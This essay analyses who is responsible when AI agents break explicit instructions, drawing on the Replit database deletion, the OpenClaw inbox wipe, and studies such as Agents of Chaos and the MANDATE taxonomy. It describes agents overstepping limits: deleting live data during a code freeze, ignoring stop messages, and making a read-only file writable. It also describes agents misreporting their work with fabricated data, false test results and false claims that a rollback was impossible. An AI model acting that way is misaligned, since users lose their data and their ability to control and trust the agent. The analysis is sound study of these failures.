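# When an AI agent acts against explicit instructions: who is responsible

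## Delegating a task to an AI agent, and the kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending messages, over many steps and often with nobody watching each one. People direct agents in ordinary language, and some of their instructions set limits, such as leaving a folder alone, spending no more than a set amount or asking before acting. Sometimes the agent takes a forbidden action anyway. When harm follows, the parties involved include the user who gave the instructions, the company that sells the agent, the company that trained its model, and the companies whose systems the agent acted on. People who discuss these cases use words like "disobey" and "ignore", which here describe how the agent's behaviour differed from its instructions, not what, if anything, it intended.

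### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the business software community SaaStr, gave himself 30 days to build a working app without a programmer. He used Replit, a service whose customers describe an app in plain English while an AI agent writes the code, a practice called vibe coding. He posted about it on X almost daily and was delighted at first. After three and a half days he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25-a-month plan, but he wrote that he wasn't even mad about it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

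Gil recounts in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day, well before the deletion, the agent was overwriting parts of the app unasked, generating false reports and filling the database with fictional people. Lemkin later described one database of 4,000 fictional records. On July 17 he complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and misreporting the results of a unit test (a small automated check that a piece of code works). In the day-by-day accounts, most of the fabrication came before the deletion, although SFist, a San Francisco news site, described it as an attempt to hide the deletion. The order matters for judging Lemkin's responsibility because it shows that he knew the agent's output was unreliable before the deletion.

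Lemkin responded with standing instructions in a file called replit.md, which told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change before making it, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. He also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody alters the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". His company's own account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, counts eleven warnings in capitals and ties them to the freeze. The Register reports that Lemkin used the same number in a video about the agent's errors, including the fictional people, but there it is less clear what he had forbidden eleven times. The Stack pointed out that he did not post his exact prompts or the entire sequence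 of events. It seems safe to accept that he gave an explicit order, but the evidence for its full wording and timing comes from his posts and from screenshots of the agent's replies.

On July 18 Lemkin reported that the production database, which held the app's live data, was gone. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) reproduces the agent's first message about the loss, which said that the database "appears empty" and that something had apparently cleared it since his last session. When Lemkin pressed, the agent wrote that it had run a database command, `npm run db:push`, without his permission, and that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. The records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies had disappeared. Fortune quoted the agent's text calling this "a catastrophic failure on my part". When Lemkin asked the agent to score the severity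 out of 100, it answered 95.

A confession of this kind is weak evidence because a model writes it after the event. This one is also incomplete, because if the database already looked empty before the command ran, the command does not explain why. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, provided better evidence when he wrote on July 20 that "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database".

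The agent's output then misled Lemkin by stating that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database and that every version was destroyed. On July 19 he reported that the rollback had worked. Replit attributed the false statement to "hallucination", the usual term for made-up information that a model presents as fact. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Masad also said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide, which was available to Lemkin, described a rollback covering database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he had since learned.

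The lasting damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. According to heise, Lemkin called the project a demo app, though its data was real, and lost around 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives the same figure for the time he spent building before the deletion, so it may reflect the work he had put in more than the work he permanently lost.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened" (Athrappully, 2025, *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*). He also announced that Replit was separating its development and production databases and working on a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without it changing anything. Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!" The same day, he tried another freeze. He wrote that there was no way to enforce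 one in apps like Replit, and said that the agent broke the new freeze within seconds of that post.

During the incident, Lemkin wrote that he understood Replit to be "a tool, with flaws like every tool", and asked how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". The agent had not ignored all orders, since it had followed enough of them to build him most of an app. But his complaint treats the agent both as a flawed tool and as something that takes orders. Someone who buys a flawed tool should expect it to fail sometimes and should limit the harm a failure can do, while someone who gives an order expects the order to be enough. It is easy to see an AI agent both ways, and the two views lead to opposite conclusions about who should have done what.

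### From the user to the database

Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* describes an AI agent as a fairly simple computer program running in a loop. The program sends a language model text that prompts it to suggest a next action. It then carries out the action, adds the relevant results to the text, and sends the text back to the model. The model only produces text, so it affects the world only through the program.

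Lemkin's task followed that path. He typed a request into Replit's product. Replit's software combined it with other material, such as earlier steps and standing instructions, into the context, which is the text a model works from when it produces its next output. The model returned a next step, which was apparently a database command when the damage occurred. Replit's software ran the command using access it already had, and the database carried it out because it was valid. The freeze instruction, "NO MORE CHANGES", existed only as words in the model's context, so the command that reached the database contained no trace of it.

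A different party is responsible for each point on the route. Lemkin was the user, who set the task and gave the instructions. Replit was the agent provider, the company that builds and sells the agent product around a model. Anthropic was the model developer. The Stack reports that Lemkin's agent ran on a combination of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and according to heise he had by then moved to Sonnet, apparently because of cost and performance. There was also an infrastructure provider, a company that runs the systems an agent acts on. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, an outside firm called Neon hosted Replit's development databases until December 4, 2025, and under that arrangement development and production shared a single database. Lemkin's records were presumably on Neon's systems too.

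These parties had very unequal control. Replit chose which models to offer, connected them to the database and decided which actions would need a person's approval. Anthropic trained the models but did not decide what Replit would connect them to. Neon, on this reconstruction, executed a command that looked like any other. Lemkin could choose how to word his instructions and could stop using the product. Replit tells customers in its guide to vibe coding that they do not have to be developers, but it leaves them "the decision about what ships". One company can also be both model developer and agent provider, as Anthropic is with its own coding agent, Claude Code, which leaves a user one fewer company to pursue when something goes wrong.

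### Instructions and permissions

An instruction is a direction in words. A permission, as engineers use the term, is what the surrounding software allows the agent to do. Lemkin had instructed the agent not to make changes, but its permissions allowed it to wipe the live data. According to JikGuard's *Bad vibes* (2025), a reprint of a ZDNET report, when people asked why he had given an agent access to a production database, he answered, "I didn't give it permission or ever know it had permission."

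The word has two meanings in that sentence. The first time it means authorisation, and Lemkin was right about that, since he had told the agent the opposite. The second time it means technical access, a feature of Replit's design that he had not discovered. In its account, SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and replies that it never imagined the preview and development databases would be the same one. A more experienced builder might have checked, but checking would not have given Lemkin an easy solution. An answer in *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, explains that the platform did not directly allow separate databases for development and production, and suggests workarounds.

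Replit's main fix was to change the agent's permissions rather than its instructions. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes how Replit separated development and production databases for new apps within days. According to the current documentation, the agent can read production data through a read-only copy but cannot alter it. This restriction applies regardless of what text the model produces or whether the user remembered to forbid changes.

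Some routes to the live data remain. When the agent restructures the development database, for instance by deleting a column, the change passes to production the next time the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user agrees. Replit also released the planning mode it had promised, called Plan Mode. Its announcement, excerpted by PulseAugur, describes a space for discussion that starts no changes to the code. SaaStr had doubted beforehand that such a mode would truly enforce a freeze. The doubt seems fair, because a freeze also has to hold when the agent is in its ordinary building mode, where it still depends on the agent following instructions.

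An agent with wide permissions still departs from its instructions when it does what the user forbade, just as a house-sitter who holds every key still does wrong by entering the one room the owner has put off limits. But whoever set the wide permissions shares responsibility. In the Replit case that was the agent provider. In a deletion reported by Fortune (2026), the safety checks that should have prevented it were gone, and the user, a developer named Grigorev, spoke of "mistakes I made". Fortune notes that Claude Code lets users specify actions for which the agent must ask first, and that some coders prefer to let it decide more on its own, partly to save time. A user who loosens such a setting has weaker grounds for complaint than one who never had it.

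### Five meanings of "responsible"

People who argue over whether Lemkin or Replit was responsible often mean different things by "responsible". They may mean that a party caused the harm, deserves blame, owes an explanation, owes repair or compensation, or has a duty to prevent it from happening again. In a simple case these all fall on one party, but in the Replit case they fall on different parties.

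Masad's statement that the agent deleted the data is about the firmest public evidence on causation. Storms and faulty valves also cause harm, even when nobody has done wrong. The agent was also only one of several causes. Without the shared database, the same command would have destroyed only test data, and if Lemkin had stopped after several days of fabricated records, the agent would have had no session in which to run it.

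Blame requires more than having helped cause the harm. Roughly, the party must have known or been in a position to know what might happen, and must have been able to act otherwise. Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" while it gave the agent access to live data, and that seems a stronger ground for blame than the particular command the model generated. ZDNET's writer criticized Lemkin, saying he would have stopped the project himself once the false test results appeared, and The Stack questioned whether Lemkin was gullible enough to accept a probabilistic model's output without question. The charge of gullibility applies to his belief that the data was beyond recovery. It applies less to his reliance on the freeze, because he could hardly guard against access he did not know the agent had. If the agent cannot bear blame, and no person or company bears enough of it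 to match the harm, the case leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Whoever has the records has a duty to explain what happened. Replit ran the software and could reconstruct what it had done, so the company was right to promise a postmortem whether or not it was at fault. Lemkin had a duty to explain too, because he accused a company in a post that drew almost 2.5 million views, and anyone trying to judge the accusation needs the prompts he did not post. The agent's own account was a poor substitute for the postmortem or the prompts, because the same agent had written the false test reports.

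Repairing the harm is a separate responsibility, and a company can offer to do it without conceding blame. Masad's refund would return what Lemkin had paid Replit, an amount that has little to do with the value of 100 hours of his time. If the app had already had paying customers who lost data, they would probably have turned first to Lemkin's company, whatever Replit's share of the fault, and his company would then have had to seek the money from Replit. Liability, the legal duty to compensate or be punished, can exist without moral fault.

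The duty to prevent a repetition is forward-looking and falls on anyone able to fulfil it. Only Replit could separate the databases for all its customers at once. Lemkin accepted part of the duty when he wrote on July 22 that anyone using agents must "100% understand what data they can touch". He also remarked that the apology the agent had written at his request came with "zero guarantee of future compliance", and the broken freeze of July 20 supported this. Rival providers with the same arrangement had reason to change it as soon as the story broke, though they had not harmed Lemkin and owed him nothing.

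To judge responsibility fairly, we therefore have to establish first what the user ordered and how the agent departed from it. We then ask why the agent did so and how often such agents do, because the answers determine what the user had a right to expect. Next we consider who could have prevented the harm and how difficult that would have been, since it makes little sense to blame a party that could have done nothing. We consider legal liability last, because whether a court orders a company to pay does not always depend on whether the company was to blame.

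## What was ordered, and how the agent departed from it

An agent breaks an explicit instruction only when it does something it was forbidden to do, but people often also complain that it ignored their instructions when it did something they had merely assumed it wouldn't do. To show that an agent disobeyed an explicit instruction, a user has to show that someone stated the instruction, that it covered the act, that the person who gave it had the authority to do so, that it did not conflict with another valid instruction, and that the agent could have carried it out. If any of these conditions is not met, the agent may still have done damage, but the user has a different complaint, perhaps against a different party.

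### Testing the instruction

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Reddit complaints about agents into short first-person scenarios. The details are partly invented, but the situations come from real reports. In one scenario, a user asked a coding agent for a couple of small changes. The agent made them and then pushed them to the project's shared online copy, overwriting a version that the user had been keeping clean. The user had said nothing about pushing, so the agent broke no stated instruction, but the complaint is fair because most programmers would expect an agent to ask first. In another scenario, the agent rewrote large parts of the project after the user had plainly told it "Do not touch other files" and had it repeat the rules back.

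It can be harder to tell whether an instruction covered the act. One user told an agent to work only in the folder for a payments service and not to touch anything else. The agent looked around other folders and edited a settings file in an unrelated project. Editing a file clearly counts as touching it, but it is less clear whether reading one does. A user worried about exposed passwords would object to the reading, while a user worried about broken code probably wouldn't. An instruction can also cover more than its literal words because of its purpose. Someone who forbids an agent to delete customer records has also forbidden it to overwrite every record with blanks.

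Suppose a finance manager tells a purchasing agent not to pay any invoice above $5,000 without her approval. A supplier then emails the agent, says its invoice is exempt, and tells the agent to pay today. The supplier has no authority to give the agent instructions, so the agent would disobey the manager by paying and would disobey nobody by refusing.

Some instructions only appear to conflict. A user might say on Monday that the agent must never email clients without showing her the draft, and on Wednesday tell it to send a particular client an invoice immediately. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on rules that OpenAI published in February 2025, says that those rules rank explicit instructions above implicit ones from the same source, and then later ones above earlier ones. On that approach, the agent may send the invoice, and Monday's rule still covers every other email. A goal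 and a limit can actually conflict. If a user tells an agent to make all the tests pass without editing them, and one test is wrong, the agent can't do both and should report this. But a limit that only makes a goal harder to reach doesn't conflict with it. Otherwise, an agent could use any obstacle as an excuse to ignore the limit.

Finally, an agent with no way to delete emails can't obey an order to delete one. But the agent's statement that something is impossible is weak evidence. One Reddit user complained that an agent claimed it couldn't email anyone when it had a Gmail connection. An instruction can also drop out of the context, so that the model no longer has it as input. Dismissing a user's complaint on that ground would be unfair, because the agent provider's software assembles the context and the user usually can't see the result. We should therefore ask whether the product as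 a whole could have complied. Lemkin's code freeze seems to pass all of these tests, though the public record of its wording has gaps.

### Whose order it was

An agent can follow instructions closely and still harm its owner, so it matters who has the authority to give them. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The study distinguishes an agent's owner, who configures it and can change or revoke its permissions, from a non-owner, meaning anyone else who interacts with it.

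In the first case, Ash, an agent, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Natalie, a non-owner, asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and it agreed. After Ash revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered partial solutions. When Natalie kept pressing, it presented a reset of the whole email account as the "nuclear" option. She approved, Ash asked her to confirm, and she approved again. Ash then wiped its own email setup. The reset affected only the local software, so Chris could still see the email on the mail company's website. He wrote "You broke my toy" and reinstalled the setup by hand.

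If we look only at Natalie's messages, Ash behaved quite well at the end, warning her that the step was drastic and asking her to confirm before taking it. But asking for confirmation protects an account's owner only if the agent asks the owner, and Natalie had no authority over the account and little to lose if it stopped working.

Shapira and colleagues report no order from Chris against resetting the account, so Ash didn't disobey an explicit instruction. Chris's complaint is that Ash acted without his authority. If he had asked for the reset and confirmed it, he could have complained about the false report that the secret was gone, but hardly about the reset. If he had told Ash never to change its email setup for anyone else, the reset would have been plain disobedience, and Natalie's request wouldn't have excused it. Shapira and colleagues discuss a possible tension between obeying the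 owner and keeping the non-owner's secret, but acknowledge that the case doesn't establish one. Much of that tension goes away because Natalie could ask for secrecy but couldn't authorise the destruction of something that belonged to Chris.

Other agents in the study also carried out most of what non-owners asked, including listing and transferring files. Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine, after the non-owner accused it of a privacy breach and claimed to be short of time. The researchers were trying to break the agents, which had few restrictions, and did not set out to measure how often such failures happen. Some requests from non-owners are valid. An owner may tell an agent to help colleagues, and a customer service agent exists to take requests from strangers. Whether an agent should comply depends on how much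 authority the owner or the agent provider gave those people, and whether the agent can reliably tell who they are.

### When a user's order yields

Users have limited authority even over their own agents. Model developers publish documents that set out whose instructions should prevail, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which every policy and instruction has a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university reference page, lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. The root and system levels include hard rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override. "Developer" here means a business that builds on the model. For an agent, this is usually the agent provider.

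OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb, where the hard safety rules override the request. When a user asks the model to roast them, the request prevails, because the policy against abuse is only a default that users can change. Conflicts in the middle of the chain matter more for everyday work with agents. Suppose a shop's agent has a rule from its provider that refunds may not exceed $50, and a customer orders it to refund $200. The provider's rule overrides the customer's order, so an agent that declines to pay the $200 has followed its instructions correctly.

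A user's order *not* to do something rarely has to yield to a higher rule. OpenAI describes its hard rules as mostly prohibitive, and an agent can nearly always obey its provider's prohibitions and its user's at the same time. There are exceptions, such as when a provider requires the agent to keep a log but the user has forbidden it to write any files. But when an agent deletes something its user told it to leave alone, a higher rule requiring the deletion would be surprising. So a provider that defends such an act by citing the chain of command should be able to name the rule.

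Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its Claude models a constitution. The version published in January 2026 puts Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users. Anthropic did not intend this as a strict ranking, because users keep some protections that operators can't remove. For example, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

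These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI states that the Model Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly", and that it covers the model and not the entire product. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also criticized the spec's examples because they tended to have obvious right answers, which left the boundaries unclear. So a user can cite the Model Spec to show that a departure was a fault by OpenAI's own standard, but can't treat it as a guarantee.

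### Refusing openly and disobeying silently

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) states that a model should obey users and developers except in categories that require "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is, roughly, an answer that helps as far as it safely can. An agent that refuses an order for a reason in the published rules is therefore behaving as intended.

An open refusal also leaves the user in control, because the user knows the work remains undone and can reword the request, do the job by hand or complain to the provider. Silent disobedience takes those options away, because the user carries on as though the agent had complied. In one of Mittal and colleagues' scenarios, an agent reported that it had created a document and updated three others, but the new document was empty and the other three were unchanged. The user could easily have dealt with a message that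 the edits had failed, but instead had to check every other report of success from that session.

A refusal isn't always legitimate just because the agent is open about it. An agent that turns down a harmless request has still failed its user, and one that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than before. An agent can refuse an order to act by doing nothing, but refusing a prohibition means doing what was forbidden. If the agent announces that it is about to delete files it was told to keep, the user has a chance to intervene, but the announcement doesn't make the deletion any more legitimate.

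The worst case is when an agent agrees to an instruction and then does what it forbids. In another scenario, a company allowed an agent to change files only in one folder. When the agent suggested changing a file elsewhere, the user said that the location was read-only and told it to just propose the change. The agent answered "ok", then changed the file's access settings to make it writable and overwrote it. The user had offered an easy way to comply, so the agent can't be excused on the ground that its instructions conflicted.

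### What users complain about

To find out how agents depart from what users expect, Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They excluded outages, general grumbling and cases in which the agent simply wasn't good enough at the task. They then built a taxonomy called MANDATE, which has 23 kinds of failure in seven groups, and had a language model sort the posts. It identified 4,367 posts that reported at least one failure and 6,623 failure instances within them. The kinds closest to disobedience are these:

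| What the agent did | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction about how to do the work | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from an approved plan or expected procedure | 763 | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Acted outside its assigned role | 52 | 0.8% |

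Broken explicit instructions were the second most common kind, at 13.0%, behind agents that kept running without making progress, at 15.4%. But these categories don't match the tests for an explicit instruction very well. The payments folder scenario illustrates the category for work outside the task, even though the user had stated the limit, and the read-only file scenario illustrates the category for bypassed controls. The 13.0% therefore probably leaves out many broken instructions. It may also include some that would fail the tests, since the posts give only the user's side.

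Approved plans are a borderline case. In one scenario, a user wanted to stop an app from creating two kinds of notification. The agent proposed a plan that included a tool for deleting old notifications, which the user could run later. It then ran a command that emptied the entire live database. The user had never forbidden such a command, but had accepted a plan that didn't include one. It seems reasonable to treat explicit approval of a specific plan as an instruction to follow it. The category also covers plans that users accepted only tacitly, and in those cases it is less clear that the agent disobeyed.

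These percentages are shares of reported failures. Nobody counted the tasks that went well, so the percentages don't measure how often agents fail. If agents became ten times more reliable at everything, there would be fewer complaints, but the shares could stay the same. The 4,367 posts are just under 3% of the full 163,487, but that isn't a failure rate either, because most posts weren't reports on a particular task. People are also more likely to post about dramatic or infuriating failures, and the language model missed about a third of the failures that human annotators identified in a test sample.

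The same caution applies to the trend. Over the 18 months, the share of complaints in MANDATE's "adherence" group fell from 31.43% to 20.65%. The group includes broken instructions, departures from plans, and two rarer kinds of planning failure. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks and ran into other problems. That is plausible, but the share of complaints about wasted time and resources grew over the same period, and growth in one category lowers the shares of the others even if the number of broken instructions stays the same.

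Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced agent users. Each read scenarios for five kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced them, and rated them from 1 to 5 for severity and for how easy they were to notice. A failure's rank by number of Reddit reports had essentially no correlation with how many participants had experienced it, which is another reason not to treat its share of Reddit reports as the rate at which it occurs.

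Participants tended to judge the more severe failures harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). Bypassing a security control had the highest average severity, at 4.24, and taking consequential steps without asking was also among the severe, hard-to-notice failures. Asking for permission unnecessarily scored only 1.93. These ratings are perceptions, and some participants were rating failures they had only imagined. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. Even so, the result weakens the argument that the user should simply have watched the agent, because the most severe failures may be the ones users are least likely to notice.

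Changing the instructions was the most common remedy participants described, at 36%. People who had experienced a failure leaned towards new instructions and more checking, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Clearer instructions help when the original ones were vague, but they are an odd remedy when the agent has broken clear ones.

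### Good results without authorisation

Users may object to what an agent did even when they are content with the result. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this "delegation regret". They had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including drafting and sending an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 identified the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, although they rated the result 3.70 out of 5 for success on average. When asked how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, they gave an average rating of 4.65 for the email and 2.40 for checking whether an assignment was ready to submit. A mistake with the assignment could have been more serious, but students could check the agent's answer before submitting anything, and they could not recall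 the email once it was sent.

Pochampally and colleagues interpret this as regret that the agent went beyond what the users would have authorised. But the task was to draft *and send* an email, and one participant acknowledged telling the agent to send it once it was written. That participant still thought there should have been a safeguard letting a person review it first. So a user can feel this regret even when the agent followed instructions, as it did in that participant's case.

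This seems to me more a reasonable complaint about the product's design than a case of disobedience. People who ask a human assistant to send an important letter often expect to see it first, and they don't always think to say so. A provider can anticipate this and build in a preview. The study can't establish how common the feeling is, because it involved 20 students at one university, a single agent and a fixed order of tasks, and the email went to a test account. But it shows why a user's satisfaction with the output doesn't settle whether the agent was entitled to act.

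### Can anyone give a tool an order?

So far I have assumed that a user can order an agent to do something. When an officer orders a soldier to hold fire, the officer's authority makes the order a reason not to shoot. A soldier who understands this and shoots anyway is disobedient in the full sense. A prompt, by contrast, is an input that changes which outputs a model is likely to produce. Suppose an agent would delete a certain folder in one run out of 20 if nobody mentioned it, and in one run out of 1,000 if the user forbade it. In the run where the agent deletes the folder despite the prohibition, it need not have made anything like a soldier's choice to defy an officer.

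An agent's probabilistic behaviour doesn't settle whether it can take orders, since soldiers aren't perfectly predictable either. Unlike a thermostat, an agent responds to the meaning of an instruction. It can often follow the same instruction in different words or another language, and apply it to a file that the user never mentioned. One could reasonably call this taking orders in a functional sense. It is much harder to show that an instruction counts as a reason *for* the agent. Its ability to repeat the rules is poor evidence of that, since the agent in the scenario repeated them and then rewrote the project. Shapira and colleagues sensibly use words like "refused" as shorthand for observable behaviour and reserve "responsibility" for people and institutions.

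If I tell a competent employee not to open the safe and he opens it, most of the blame passes to him, because he understood the order and could have followed it. If an AI agent can't take on responsibility in this way, giving it an instruction doesn't move any responsibility onto it. A user who knows that an agent often ignores a certain kind of instruction also can't always claim to have done enough by repeating it.

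Whichever view we take, we can still compare the user's words with the agent's acts and establish that the agent departed from them. Other people can also learn from those words what the user agreed to. A provider that sells a product as one that customers can direct in plain English can't reasonably treat a customer's prohibition as meaningless because the software processed it as an input. Even if "NO MORE CHANGES" was never an order in the full sense, it is good evidence that Lemkin didn't consent to the changes.

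## Why agents act against instructions they were given

When an agent deletes files after its user told it not to, who is responsible can depend on the cause, which the deletion alone doesn't reveal. The model may have had the prohibition in its context and generated the command anyway, or the prohibition may have dropped out of the context before the deletion. The provider's own instructions may also have conflicted with the user's.

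### An instruction changes the odds

A language model produces text one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next, given everything in its context. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the command is complete. An instruction such as "do not delete anything" is part of the context, so it makes the tokens of a delete command less probable, usually much less. But this process doesn't compare the finished command with the instruction, so any such check has to come from separate software.

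*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested agents built on seven models on nine tasks, each ending in a request that broke a rule. One request was to email a contract to an outside lawyer when company policy allowed email only within the company. The agents took the forbidden action in 47% of runs without the rule and in none of 189 runs with the rule in context. A rule in context can therefore work very well, at least in scripted sessions that end in a single decision, though the margin of error in a larger repeat allowed for a true failure rate of up to 1.4%.

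### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

People often explain an agent's disobedience by saying that the model is probabilistic. This can mean that the software picks tokens partly at random. A token with a probability of 5% is then picked about one time in 20, so two runs from the same context can end differently. Engineers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software takes the most probable token each time.

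They may also mean that nobody can reliably predict how an agent will behave in one situation from how it behaves in another. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve a user's rules when they summarise a long conversation. GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98% of the rules with some material and as few as 6.7% with other material. A user who had tried it only on the easier material would have had no reason to expect the lower figure.

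Removing the randomness doesn't remove disobedience. Suppose, to simplify, that a forbidden command is a single choice with a probability of 60% in a particular context. With random sampling, the agent disobeys in about 60% of runs. With sampling switched off, it takes the most probable option and disobeys every time. (If the probability had been 5%, switching sampling off would have made it obey every time.)

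Blame depends partly on how often the same context leads to a deletion. If it happens in one run out of 1,000, the user was unlucky, and even a careful provider might have missed the problem in testing. If it happens in every run, a provider that tested that situation once would have found the problem. So a provider that defends itself by calling its agent probabilistic hasn't explained much unless it also says how often the failure occurs.

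### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running it on a Mac mini. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too and "suggest what you would archive or delete". She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

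The agent started clearing the inbox without waiting. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. In comments in its commands, the agent described trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list as the "Nuclear option" and wrote "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue asked from her phone at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and killed the processes by hand. The agent later said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

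Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This is consistent with a March 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction*, which says that later requests to the model use the summary and the recent messages. An instruction missing from both could have no effect. But her explanation remains a hypothesis. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises TechCrunch's report, says only that she "believes" compaction was the cause. People Managing People, a publication for HR managers, later stated as fact that the instruction "didn't get overruled, it got dropped".

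Compaction is a much weaker explanation for why the agent kept deleting after the stop messages, because they were among the newest in the conversation and OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact. The software may have held them back until the agent finished its current run, so that the model never received them. Or the model may have received them, but a context full of delete commands made another delete command more probable than stopping. A delivery failure would suggest that the software's designers were responsible, while the second explanation would suggest that the fault lay more with the model. Tom's Hardware also reports that commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. None of her four timed messages was just that word, so if the commenters were right, sending "stop" alone might have worked.

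Yue wasn't sure she had the whole explanation either. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find in its setup files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as adding that maybe she had missed something, and "that's the part I haven't figured out yet". She called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of using the agent on a toy inbox had made her overconfident. By her account, the agent failed on the real inbox because the session was long, and the toy inbox had only shown how it behaved in short ones.

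### When a summary drops the instruction

Wang and colleagues modelled an experiment on Yue's case. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and had tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted it to resume but did not approve any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

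The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Losing an instruction therefore makes an agent much more likely, but not certain, to act against it, which is one reason users may not notice the loss.

Chen tested whether a long conversation alone makes a model called GLM-5.1 break a rule, even when nothing drops out. The model never broke the rule in a long conversation that still contained it. When it worked from a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. Chen also changed which model wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from a DeepSeek model's. The samples were small, at 15 runs each, but the result suggests that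 an agent can look disobedient because of a summary that another model wrote.

Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose when a model summarises an agent's conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 requirements and limits. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the feature requests but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a requested feature from the files it has already written, whereas a rule against touching something may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues suspect that the summarising model keeps what is needed to continue the task, which doesn't include the prohibition.

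Asking the model to preserve limits doesn't stop summaries from losing them. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The task had three rules. On average, the first summary left out about one and the tenth about two. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so later summaries didn't recover a lost rule.

The effect of compaction also depends on where an instruction is placed. When Chen put a rule in the system message, the opening block of instructions that agent software often preserves, compaction caused no extra violations. When he gave the same rule as a standing instruction from the user, violations rose by 50 percentage points. A provider can therefore protect its own rules from compaction while leaving its customers' rules exposed.

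### When the goal outweighs the instruction

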